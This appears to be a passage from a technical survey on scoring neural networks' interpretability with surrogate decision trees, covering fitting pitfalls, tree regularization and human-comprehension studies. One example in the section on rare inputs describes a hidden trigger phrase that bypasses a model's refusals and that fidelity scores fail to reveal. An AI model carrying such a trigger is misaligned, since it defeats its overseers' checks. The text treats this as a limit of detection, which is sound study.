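Readers can also use the counts to estimate the F1 at another base rate. This tree has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3.75%. If both rates stayed the same for users whose prompts the model refuses only 2% of the time, the tree's F1 would be about 0.44.

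## How features, fitting method and test inputs change the result

A tree's score is based on its errors, which depend on the features it can use, the fitting method, the number of examples used for fitting, and the test inputs. Changing any of these can make the same model look simpler or more complicated.

### Missing facts and facts that contain the answer

A tree scores lower when facts are missing from its vocabulary and higher when the vocabulary includes facts that combine many others. For example, whether a move in Othello captures a line of four discs depends on six squares. Suppose a unit is on exactly when all six squares are in the right state, and each is in the right state 60% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the tree's F1 at each depth, with and without the extra fact "a move here would capture four discs along this row", which a short program works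 out from the board.

| Vocabulary | Depths 1 to 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six squares | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The six squares and the extra fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the extra fact, the tree has to check the squares one by one. When four are in the right state, the unit is on only 36% of the time, so the leaf still predicts "off". When five are, it is on 60% of the time, and the tree predicts "on" with perfect recall and a precision of 0.6. With the extra fact, one question is enough for the same unit, because the program has already done the six checks.

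In the extreme case, the vocabulary contains the label. If the label is whether OthelloGPT treats C4 as a legal move, and the vocabulary includes "C4 is a legal move", a tree with a single question will get an almost perfect score. This confirms that the network has learned when C4 is legal, but not that the rule is simple. To check for such features, a researcher can remove each one in turn and refit the tree. If the score drops sharply when a feature is removed, the researcher should ask whether a reader could tell if that feature is true of a new input without doing the model's whole task.

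The way features are expressed can change the result even when the information is the same. The OthelloGPT trees can test whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs". If they could only test whether it is black or white, a tree would have to test whose turn it is and then repeat any rule about "my" discs for each player. A rule with four conditions would then need a tree of depth 5, which is beyond the study's limit.

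*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also tried giving the trees the board state as probes read it from the network's activations. These trees did about as well as trees given the true board, so differences between the real board and the network's version of it are unlikely to explain many of the low scores.

In a 2025 workshop paper, *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations*, d'Aquin and Klochko propose a measure that makes the dependence on vocabulary explicit. They take their vocabulary from a knowledge graph, a database that links things through named properties, and describe a unit's score as its interpretability with respect to that graph. For each unit, they find the 20 inputs that activate it most and the 20 that activate it least, look up the properties of all 40, and fit a shallow tree to separate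 the two groups.

The first test used a language model that reads painters' biographies and predicts whether a major museum exhibits their work. For one unit, a tree of depth 3 reached 92.5% accuracy and mainly picked out painters of the socialist realism movement. The next test used a network that predicts a material's formation energy, the change in energy when the material forms from its elements. The table shows the average accuracy of single-question trees, as a range over seven layers. Each average covers only the 16 best trees in a layer.

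| Units | Accuracy at depth 1 |
|---|---|
| The layer's own activations | 74% to 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 78% to 84% |
| Clusters of similar activations | 78% to 87% |

Several features of the method raise these numbers. One is that the knowledge graph includes formation energy, which the network predicts, so a unit that only tracks the network's answer would get a very short description. In the earliest layer studied, formation energy was one of the three properties that the one-question trees for clusters used most.

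Forty examples are also very few for a search through many properties. If a researcher tries 100 unrelated yes-or-no properties, each true half the time, the best one will by luck separate the two groups with about 71% accuracy. Luck may account for much of the result for the layer's own activations, since d'Aquin and Klochko describe no separate test set for the trees.

Averaging the 16 best trees also makes the comparison between kinds of unit uneven. The smallest layer has 16 activations and 48 autoencoder units, so the average covers all of its activations but only the best third of its autoencoder units.

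d'Aquin and Klochko point out that a low score can mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that the graph is incomplete. They see the second possibility as useful, because it could show experts which concepts to add.

### Facts that only matter together

Greedy fitting chooses each question for its immediate gain, so it can miss facts that are informative only in combination. The standard example is exclusive-or. Suppose a model refuses a prompt if exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true, and all four combinations are equally common. The model refuses half of the prompts where A is true and half of those where A is false, so asking about A leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5. The gain is zero, and the same is true for B. A tree that tests both facts always predicts the model's behaviour correctly, but the zero gains give greedy fitting no basis for choosing either fact first.

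In real training data, the gains are never exactly zero, because every fact correlates slightly with the label by chance. If the vocabulary contains A, B and 18 irrelevant facts, greedy fitting will start with A or B only about one time in ten. When it does, asking about the other one next raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Otherwise, the accuracy of a depth-2 tree stays close to 50%, and the model looks opaque even though its rule can be stated in one sentence.

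Searching for the best tree as a whole would avoid this problem, but it takes a lot of computation. Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 that constructing optimal trees is NP-complete (cited in Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025, *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*). Recent programs nevertheless find the best tree for many practical problems. Once they have fixed the first question, they can solve its two branches independently. The same group of examples often recurs after a different sequence of questions, so the programs store its solution and reuse it.

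*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compares exact and greedy fitting on 109 real data sets and on artificial ones. On average, the exact method found smaller and more accurate trees. The gap widened with more data, although some researchers had expected it to close. At a fixed depth, the greedy method never found the best tree, however many examples it had. Without a depth limit, greedy trees matched or exceeded the best tree's accuracy but remained larger. A researcher who gets a low score from a greedy tree at a fixed depth therefore can't rule out a bad fit just by adding data.

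*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports an average gap of only a few percentage points of accuracy on new data. That figure comes from trees trained on true answers, so the gap could be different for surrogate trees. The gap can also be much larger in particular cases, such as exclusive-or, where it is 50 points.

Greedy fitting may inflate a tree's depth more than it reduces its accuracy. In a 1995 experiment that van der Linden and colleagues describe, Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and fitted greedy trees to the data. The greedy trees' maximum depth was about twice the true depth, but their average path length, the number of questions per input, was very close to the best possible. If the same holds for surrogates, a score based on the smallest sufficient depth will exaggerate a model's complexity, and one based on average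 path length will be more reliable.

An exact program can also maximise fidelity directly. Greedy fitting needs a substitute such as Gini impurity, because a useful first question often leaves both groups with the same most common label, so fidelity rises only after the next question. Van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees were significantly more accurate when fitted with such substitutes than when fitted to maximise accuracy at every step, and that the opposite was true for exact trees.

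A researcher can check whether a low score comes from a poor fit or a complex model by refitting the tree with an exact program at the same depth. If the score rises sharply, greedy fitting was the problem. If the dataset is too large for this, the researcher can optimise the top of the tree exactly and fit the lower questions greedily, a compromise the survey describes.

Researchers can also test the fitting procedure on a model whose rule is known. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) generated random trees of depth 2 to 5, trained a network on each, and tried to recover the trees from the networks. Its recovery method uses the networks' activations, but a researcher could fit an ordinary surrogate tree to the same networks. If the procedure fails on a network that has learned a tree of depth 3, researchers can learn little about another model from the procedure's failure on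 it.

### Diagonal boundaries

An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, as in the Mountain Car task. Suppose a model approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is higher than their expenses, with both scaled from 0 to 1 and all combinations equally likely. On a graph of income against expenses, the boundary between approval and refusal is a diagonal line.

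The best possible fidelity at depth d is 1 − 1/2^(d+1). Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses a rectangle over a horizontal distance L, there is an area of at least L²/2 on each side of the line, and the leaf is wrong about one of them. The tree has at most 2^d leaves, and the total error is smallest when they divide the diagonal equally:

2^d × (1/2^d)² / 2 = 1/2^(d+1).

The tree agrees with the model on 75% of inputs at depth 1, 87.5% at depth 2 and 98.4% at depth 5. It needs depth 6 to reach 99%. If the features include "income minus expenses", a single split gives 100%.

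One remedy is to let each question combine several features. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2024) argues that standard programs such as CART and C4.5 can produce small, accurate imitations of neural networks only for very small problems. Hada and colleagues instead used a tree whose questions test weighted sums of features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Their tree took the activations of 8,192 neurons as input and imitated the final layers of VGG16, an image classifier, on 16 classes of photographs.

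The network had a test error of 6.79%, compared with 7.90% for a tree with 39 nodes and 9.56% for a smaller tree with 15 questions and one leaf for each class. The smaller tree grouped many classes by their usual surroundings, for example by putting killer whales near speedboats, which suggests that the network relies partly on backgrounds.

These trees are small only in their number of questions. The 15 questions use 408 different neurons, at least 27 per question on average, and the neurons have no names. Most of the network's computation also happens before the tree's first question, as in Chyung and colleagues' experiment with concept classifiers. A fidelity score from such a tree is therefore not comparable with one from a tree whose questions each use a single, readable fact.

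### Small samples and interchangeable features

A shortage of training examples most affects the questions deep in a tree, so researchers should check for a shortage with the deepest trees they use. The OthelloGPT study varied the number of training games with trees of depth 8 and found that 6,000 games were nearly enough, so this should also hold for its main trees, which have depth 4.

The questions in a tree can keep changing long after its fidelity score has settled. Suppose the refusal vocabulary includes both "mentions a weapon" and "mentions violence", and the two facts agree on 98% of prompts. Their gains will be almost equal, so a small change in the training data can decide which one goes at the top of the tree. All the questions below may then change too. Fidelity barely changes because the two facts predict refusals about equally well, but a reader would get a different explanation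 of what triggers them.

*Approximation Trees* (2018) tested how much the tree varies between fits by fitting trees of up to 31 questions to the same random forest 100 times. With the baseline method, almost every one of the 100 trees was different. The paper's own method keeps generating inputs for the forest to label until the best question is clearly better than the alternatives, and this produced a small number of recurring trees. Complete agreement is still hard to achieve, because if each of 31 questions is the same in 95% of fits, the whole tree is the same in only 0.95^31, or about 20%, of them.

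Larger trees are harder still to stabilise. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) found that a similar procedure did not appear to improve stability on breast cancer data when trees could reach depth 7. More complex trees would have required much larger samples. When two features always agree on the available inputs, a larger sample won't help, so the researcher needs inputs on which the features differ.

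*Interpreting Random Forests* explains that CART tends to favour features with many possible thresholds, because each threshold is another chance to reduce impurity. In the refusal example, the number of words in a prompt can be split in hundreds of places, while "names a private person" can be split in only one, so CART can choose an irrelevant word count over a weakly relevant yes-or-no fact. Conditional inference trees reduce this bias by choosing the feature with a statistical test before looking for a threshold.

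A simple check is to refit the tree on many random resamples of the data and record how often each feature appears near the top. If the score is stable but the features vary, the researcher can report the score but shouldn't present one tree's splits as the reasons for the model's behaviour.

### Do surrogates use the same variables as the model?

*Interpreting Random Forests* tested 12 ways of describing a random forest in a simpler form. In its simulations, the researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew which variables affected the true outcome and which were noise. One simulation had eight relevant variables and 92 noise variables. These are some of the results, as medians over 100 repetitions:

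| Method | Relevant variables used | Noise variables used |
|---|---|---|
| One tree selected from the forest | 100% | 100% |
| Linear model | 100% | 23.9% |
| Node harvest (weighted average of rules) | 87.5% | 0% |
| SIRUS (weighted list of frequent rules) | 75% | 0% |
| RuleFit (rules and linear terms) | 62.5% | 0% |

In a simulation of a faulty digital display, the task was to recognise a digit from seven segments, with 17 noise variables added and only 200 training examples. An ordinary surrogate tree fitted with CART missed some of the segments and used a small proportion of the noise variables.

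A surrogate can be right to use a noise variable, meaning one irrelevant to the true outcome, because the forest may have learned to use it anyway. The tree in the first row is one of the forest's own, so the forest does use those 92 variables. A surrogate that leaves them all out describes the forest less completely, even though it describes the data better.

The study therefore also compared the variables each surrogate used with those the forest's trees used. Ranking the surrogates this way often gave a different order from ranking them by fidelity. One simulation had an exclusive-or rule involving two of 20 variables, and knowing any single variable left the probability of a positive outcome at 52.6%. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but it used quite different variables. The study concludes that matching predictions alone doesn't justify assuming that the forest makes its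 decisions the way the surrogate does.

The fitting program also affected fidelity on real data, and the effect depended on the data set. Across 39 classification tasks, a method that extracts rules from the forest had the best average rank. CART surrogates did best on the 13 largest data sets, and conditional inference trees did best on the 13 with the fewest variables. The researchers call these patterns descriptive, and they didn't tune the methods for each data set. Still, switching programs could reverse the ranking of two models trained on data sets of different sizes.

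### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

Fidelity is an average over the test inputs, so behaviour that is rare among them hardly affects it. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 test prompts meet a model's ordinary conditions for refusal, but the model has a hidden exception and answers any request that contains a certain phrase. The phrase occurs in 100 of those 20,000 prompts. A tree that has learned the ordinary conditions perfectly, but not the exception, is wrong on only those 100 prompts, or 0.1% of the total.

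| | Without the exception | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, all prompts | 100% | 99.9% |
| F1, all prompts | 1 | 0.997 |
| Fidelity, prompts with the phrase | 100% | 0% |

The tree is wrong every time the phrase appears, but its F1 falls by less than 0.003. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase.

Adding the phrase to the vocabulary probably wouldn't help. The exception affects so few prompts that a question about it can reduce the Gini impurity by at most 0.002, compared with 0.088 for the first question in the refusal example, so greedy fitting would add it last. Only about three of 3,000 training prompts would contain the phrase, so the OthelloGPT study's minimum of 50 examples per leaf would exclude the question. If the researcher suspects a particular trigger, they can write many prompts that contain it and score the tree on those separately,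 but this doesn't work for an unknown trigger.

Researchers build simplified networks to study a model's internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if they find no mechanism for deception in the simplified network, they can't conclude that the original has none, because the two may compute the same output differently. A surrogate tree gives even less assurance because it imitates only the model's outputs.

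A change in the kind of input can cause much larger errors. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a prompt based only on fact A, which isn't in the vocabulary. If fact B is in the vocabulary and agrees with A on 98% of test prompts, a tree that splits only on B has a fidelity of 98%. If A and B are unrelated in prompts from a new group of users, and each is true half the time, fidelity falls to 50%, even though the model and the tree haven't changed.

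*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of trained transformers could look faithful to the originals on familiar inputs but were less faithful on new kinds, such as code in programming languages absent from training. One simplification kept only the main components of the vectors that control attention. The paper studied simplified networks rather than trees, but a tree fitted to one set of inputs has at least as much opportunity to rely on patterns that hold only for those inputs.

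*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends treating an explanation as a scientific hypothesis that should predict when the model will generalise and when it will fail. For a surrogate tree, this means collecting a second set of inputs from a different source, scoring the tree on them without refitting it, and reporting both scores.

### Control experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many areas without correcting for chance.

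The paper argues that interpretability research needs similar checks, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In a demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier predicted whether a review was positive from the activations of an untrained language model, and did better than chance. It could do this because random weights still pass on information about which words are in the input.

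The easiest control for a surrogate tree is to shuffle the labels by randomly reassigning the model's outputs among the inputs. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of depth or cut-off, and scores the new tree on shuffled test labels. Shuffling removes any real relationship between inputs and labels, so the new tree should score no better than one that ignores its input. A higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the tree on the test data. For d'Aquin and Klochko's trees, this control would show how much of the accuracy comes from searching many properties with 40 examples.

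Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture tests a different claim, that training produced understandable units. If the untrained network's units score nearly as high, the score can't be evidence for that claim. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, a network with random weights scored about half as high as the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific versions of this control, such as randomising only one part of the network or using a copy saved partway through training. It also calls beating a random network a weak test, since several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

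Finally, a larger surrogate with the same facts and training examples shows how much of the model's behaviour is predictable from them at all. Zhang used random forests in this way for the Othello units. Combined with an exact tree, it can help explain a low score. In these invented cases, the greedy tree has the same F1 each time:

| Greedy tree, depth 3 | Best tree, depth 3 | Large forest | Likely explanation |
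|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Greedy fitting missed a good shallow tree |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 | The rule needs a deeper tree or a different form |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | The vocabulary lacks important facts, there are too few examples, or the model's outputs are partly random |

The ceiling is only as reliable as the larger surrogate used to estimate it. A forest can also struggle with exclusive-or because it grows its trees greedily. A small neural network is therefore worth trying on the same facts. The researcher can check for randomness by running the model twice on every input. If each prompt gets its usual label 95% of the time, the two runs will agree on about 90.5% of prompts, and no surrogate can be expected to exceed 95% fidelity.

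## Training a network so that a small tree fits it

Networks trained on the same task can reach similar accuracy while behaving quite differently, so it may be possible to steer training towards a network that a small tree can imitate. Wu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Sparsity* with a method they call tree regularization. Regularization adds a penalty during training to favour some models over others, and *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* suggested using it to favour interpretable ones.

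### Average path length as a penalty

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights W to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the true answers. Tree regularization adds a second term:

minimise over W: Σ_n loss(y_n, f(x_n; W)) + λ Ω(W)

Here f(x_n; W) is the network's prediction for input x_n, y_n is the true answer, and Ω(W) is the average path length of a tree fitted to the network's predictions. λ is the penalty for each question on the average path. Shortening that path from eight questions to five reduces the penalty by 3λ, so if doing so would raise the total prediction loss by 12, it is worthwhile only if λ is above 4.

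Calculating Ω takes three steps:

1. Run the network with its current weights on the training inputs and convert its probabilities to yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions, and prune questions that don't help on separate validation data.
3. Count the questions that each training input meets, and take the average.

In the e-mail tree, a message without a link reaches a leaf after one question, and any other message does so after two. If 60% of messages have no link, the average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

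Wu and colleagues chose path length over the number of nodes to avoid penalising trees in which only a few unusual inputs take long branches. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2021), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues later penalised the number of nodes on four data sets and got worse results. As λ increased, the networks tended to jump from a complex solution to a nearly trivial one.

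Networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty. But a very small change usually reverses none of the yes-or-no predictions, so the tree stays the same, while a slightly larger one can alter the tree abruptly. The penalty therefore has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues got around this with a second network, Ω̂, which takes all the weights of the first network as its input and estimates the path length. They trained it on weight settings W_j whose true path lengths they had calculated:

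minimise over ξ: Σ_j (Ω(W_j) − Ω̂(W_j; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

Here ξ stands for the estimator's weights, and the last term keeps them small. The estimator does have a gradient, so it can replace Ω in the first formula. As training changes W, old examples become misleading, so Wu and colleagues regularly retrained the estimator on recent ones. They also added randomly chosen weight settings to give the estimator more data.

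The estimator's task is difficult. The largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights, so an estimator with 25 hidden neurons needed over a million weights of its own. It learned from about 100 recorded examples plus the random ones. *Beyond Sparsity* reported that the estimates followed the true path lengths well. Two years later, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that the estimator had been very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions. Creating extra examples by mixing recent weight settings reduced the estimator's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate test, removing random choices from the tree-fitting program reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024.

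### How much accuracy the penalty costs

The main experiments in *Beyond Sparsity* used GRUs, networks with a memory of earlier time steps, for three tasks: predicting five outcomes for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, predicting 15 outcomes for 53,236 patients with HIV, and detecting "stop" sounds such as "b" and "g" in speech. Wu and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

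At equal path lengths, tree-regularized networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with standard weight penalties, for paths of 2 to 10 questions in the sepsis task and 20 to 30 in the speech task. Wu and colleagues also report that plain decision trees trained on the true answers usually couldn't match both the high AUC and the short paths. The comparison with standard penalties favours tree regularization because it was designed to reduce path length.

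The appendix gives figures for individual sepsis networks. In this table, the AUC is for predicting mechanical ventilation, and the path length is the total for five trees, one per outcome.

| Model | AUC | Total average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decision trees | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| GRU with 100 states, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| GRU with 100 states, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| GRU with 100 states, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
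| GRU with 100 states, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| GRU with 100 states, λ = 8,000 | 0.503 | 13.4 |
| GRU with 5 states, no tree penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by about a third without reducing the AUC, but with the strongest penalty the network predicted no better than chance. The much smaller network in the last row, trained with no tree penalty, had shorter paths than the large network at λ = 2,000 and a higher AUC on all five outcomes. In this range, choosing a smaller network worked better than using the penalty.

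The HIV results are more favourable. With λ at 5,000, the total path length was 23.9, compared with 62.2 for plain trees. The network's AUC was slightly higher than the trees' on two of the four outcomes listed, almost equal on the third, and clearly lower on the fourth (0.655 against 0.710). On the speech task, the penalty could only reduce the path length from about 60 to 30 before accuracy fell too far. In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues concede that a tree with an average path of 30 questions is not interpretable.

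The fidelity figures of 0.81 to 0.93 lack a baseline. For death within 90 days, a published tree shows that one sepsis network gave the same prediction for 93.6% of its training examples, so a tree with no splits would have matched it that often. The reported fidelity for this outcome is 88%, which may be no better than the baseline. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 88% comes from a smaller network and from test data. For death in hospital, the more common prediction made up only 65% of the total and fidelity was 81%, so the splits probably do help. Some of the disagreement may also come from the trees using only the current time step, while a GRU can use earlier ones.

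Tree regularization slows training mainly when the estimator has to be retrained. On the speech task, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with retraining and 2,116 seconds without tree regularization. On the sepsis task, the times were 2,015 and 822 seconds. But Wu and colleagues retrained the estimator only once every 25 passes, so the average for speech was 2,191 seconds per pass, about 4% longer than without tree regularization.

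### A separate tree for each region

A single tree short enough to follow may be unable to describe a network's behaviour on every kind of input. With a strong penalty, the network may then fail to learn part of the task, for instance by making the same prediction for a whole group of patients. The 2019 paper therefore divides the inputs into regions, such as patients with mild and severe organ failure, and fits a separate tree to each.

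Adding up the path lengths of all the regions did not work well. Removing a question from a region that needs two lowers the sum as much as removing one from a region that needs ten, so training often reduced the easy region to a constant prediction and left the hard one complicated. Wu and colleagues instead penalised only the region with the longest average path:

Ω(W) = max over regions r of APL(X_r, f),

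where APL is the average path length and X_r is the training data in region r. This kept the regions balanced, but training took about nine times as many passes, apparently because two regions took turns at being the most complex.

A function called sparsemax solved this problem by dividing the penalty among the few most complex regions. For three regions with estimated path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so training simplifies the first two together and doesn't penalize the third.

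Wu and colleagues tested the penalties on an artificial task whose true boundary runs through five rectangles at different heights. They trained on 250 noisy points and tested on 5,000.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One global tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Longest region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

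The task suits the regional method because the true rule changes from one region to the next. But regional penalties also gave the best accuracy at short path lengths on four public data sets and on the medical tasks. Average fidelity over these six data sets was 89%. The trees could differ considerably between regions. For patients with severe organ failure, the tree that approximated the network's predictions about ventilation had a single question, about level of consciousness, while the tree for patients with mild organ failure had three questions, all about oxygen.

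The path lengths don't include the work of finding the right region. That work is easy if a doctor already knows how severe a patient's condition is. But on the public data sets, a clustering algorithm chose the regions, so a reader would first have to work out which of five clusters an input belongs to. This conflicts with the paper's requirement that people be able to understand the regions.

### If the tree is good enough, why keep the network?

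In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Rudin also denies that making a model interpretable usually makes it less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use.

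Wu and colleagues reply that their networks are more accurate than plain trees with the same path length. This is most plausible for images, where networks without a penalty beat plain trees by more than 10% on two standard data sets. But as the penalty increased, the networks' accuracy fell towards that of the trees.

The 2021 paper also reports that, on one sepsis task, trees extracted from tree-regularized networks did better than CART trees of similar path length trained on the true answers. Training the network was therefore useful, but the result is also a reason to use the extracted tree and discard the network. It isn't clear that the network was needed even to get a better tree, because CART is greedy and an exact tree-fitting program might have closed the gap. Rudin objects to judging interpretable models by CART, which dates from 1984.

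One objection is that a tree too inaccurate to replace the network also fails to explain the part of the network's behaviour that matters. With yes-or-no predictions, any difference in accuracy comes from the inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 85% of the time, and they agree on 90% of inputs. When they disagree, only one can be right, which is the network on 7.5% of all inputs and the tree on 2.5%. The network's whole advantage therefore comes from inputs where the tree predicts the network's output incorrectly.

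The loss of accuracy can be large. One of Eshbaugh's linear surrogates matched an ordinarily trained network's predictions of medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data.

Wu and colleagues accept imperfect fidelity because they want the network to depart from the tree on difficult examples. Otherwise there would be no reason to use a network. They add that a user can run both models on every input and take more care when they disagree. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, people can't trust any of them. The user knows when the tree has mispredicted the network, but still has no explanation for those cases. Even when the two agree, they may base their predictions on different features. In Rudin's example, a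 surrogate predicts a reoffending score from race, while the model itself uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

### When the score becomes the target

A short tree is weaker evidence of simple behaviour if the network was trained to have one. The penalty measures path length but not fidelity, so training can also reduce it by producing behaviour that the tree-fitting program fails to capture. For example, if a network computed the parity of 20 facts, pruning would remove nearly all of the tree's useless questions and the penalty would be close to zero. The reported fidelities give no sign that training produced anything so extreme.

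The penalty depends only on the training inputs. In the medical experiments, every leaf had to contain at least 1,000 training examples, so the tree could not have a separate leaf for behaviour that affected fewer. The penalty therefore did little to discourage complicated behaviour on rare inputs, and nothing directly constrained the network on kinds of input missing from the training data. Wu and colleagues measured path length and fidelity on held-out examples, which is good evidence only about similar patients.

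The penalty favours rules that a small tree can express. One test task in *Beyond Sparsity* had a curved boundary, which the tree-regularized networks approximated with horizontal and vertical steps. A majority vote over many facts would also receive a large penalty, even if it is easy to understand.

### Work since 2025

Recent papers also aim to combine networks with simple surrogates, but they use other methods. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) trains a model and its surrogate together and compares this with fitting the surrogate afterwards. The surrogate is linear, so its disagreement with the model has a gradient and no estimator is needed.

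*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree to plan bridge maintenance, without a separate network. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of the tree's feature weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. As a result, when the soft tree is converted to one with yes-or-no questions, some questions involve only one feature and some branches disappear. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* trains the network as usual and then simplifies the extracted tree in steps, so that a reader can see what each step removes and how it affects performance.

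*TreePIN²* (2026) starts from a fitted tree. It builds a network whose initial weights reproduce the tree's paths and predictions, then trains the network further. This training may move the network away from the tree, so the tree's fidelity to the network would have to be measured again at the end.

None of these papers extends the path-length penalty to large models. The original method would be hard to scale because its estimator takes every weight of the network as an input. For a network with a billion weights, an estimator with 25 hidden neurons would need 25 billion weights in its first layer.

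## Whether a high score means that people understand the model

Wu and colleagues penalised long paths because they assumed that people find short ones easier to follow. Anyone who takes a high score as a sign that people can understand a model makes the same assumption, and also assumes that following the tree is enough to understand the model.

### Are deeper trees harder to read?

Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden neurons. For each model, participants worked out the yes-or-no answer for one input, then again after a small change to one feature. For the two models that need arithmetic, they filled in the sums step by step. The table covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem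 and said they had done their best. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last.

| Model | Correct, original input | Correct, changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

People did best with the trees, but they still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong with the tree in front of them. Mistakes like these can matter more than the surrogate's own errors. The depth-2 refusal tree agrees with the model on 93% of prompts. If a reader applied it correctly 77% of the time, and the reader's errors were independent of the tree's, the reader would predict the model correctly 0.77 × 0.93 + 0.23 × 0.07 = 73% of the time. A reader would probably do better, because a depth-2 tree should be easier to apply than the trees in the experiment,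 which had no depth limit and in one example reached depth 10.

Friedler and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on an input. In their examples, a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32, so each question adds three. For trees, the operation count therefore measures path length. Participants took longer as the count rose with every kind of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only with trees. This is good evidence that longer paths are harder to follow, but weak evidence that operation counts can be used to compare different kinds of model, because the counts for logistic regression and neural networks covered narrow ranges that didn't overlap.

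The path a reader needs may be much shorter than the tree's depth. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, put 98 questions about small trees to 69 data-mining experts, other computing specialists and students. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7, and some of their questions had more than two possible answers. Respondents also rated how hard 11 of the trees were to understand. These are the correlations between the average ratings and four properties of the trees:

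| Property of the tree | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Number of answers per question | 0.17 |

With only 11 trees, a correlation of 0.57 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Respondents also compared two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4. Only 29% saw more than a slight difference in difficulty, and they were split about evenly over which tree was easier.

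The depth of the leaf that the reader had to reach mattered much more. When respondents classified an example, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. A depth limit therefore caps the effort needed to make one prediction, but the number of leaves is a better guide to the effort needed to understand the whole tree. A tree of depth 4 can have from 5 to 16 leaves, so studies that fix the depth should also report the number of leaves.

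Piltaver and colleagues also propose a measure that adds up the number of possible answers to each question on a path, then averages these sums over all paths, weighted by how many examples follow each one. Its correlation with rated difficulty was 0.94. If every question has two answers, this measure is twice the average path length, so the correlation supports Wu and colleagues' choice of penalty.

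People who can follow a tree may still struggle to learn from it. Experts classified examples correctly 99% of the time, and students also made few errors, though about three times as many as experts. But when asked to discover something new about unusual cases, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

### The cost of new concepts

A composite fact such as "a move here would capture four discs" can replace six questions with one, but the reader has to know what the fact means. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured a similar effect with sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Each additional intermediate concept added about 6 seconds to people's answer times, compared with about 1 second for each additional rule. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had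 its own name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled it out.

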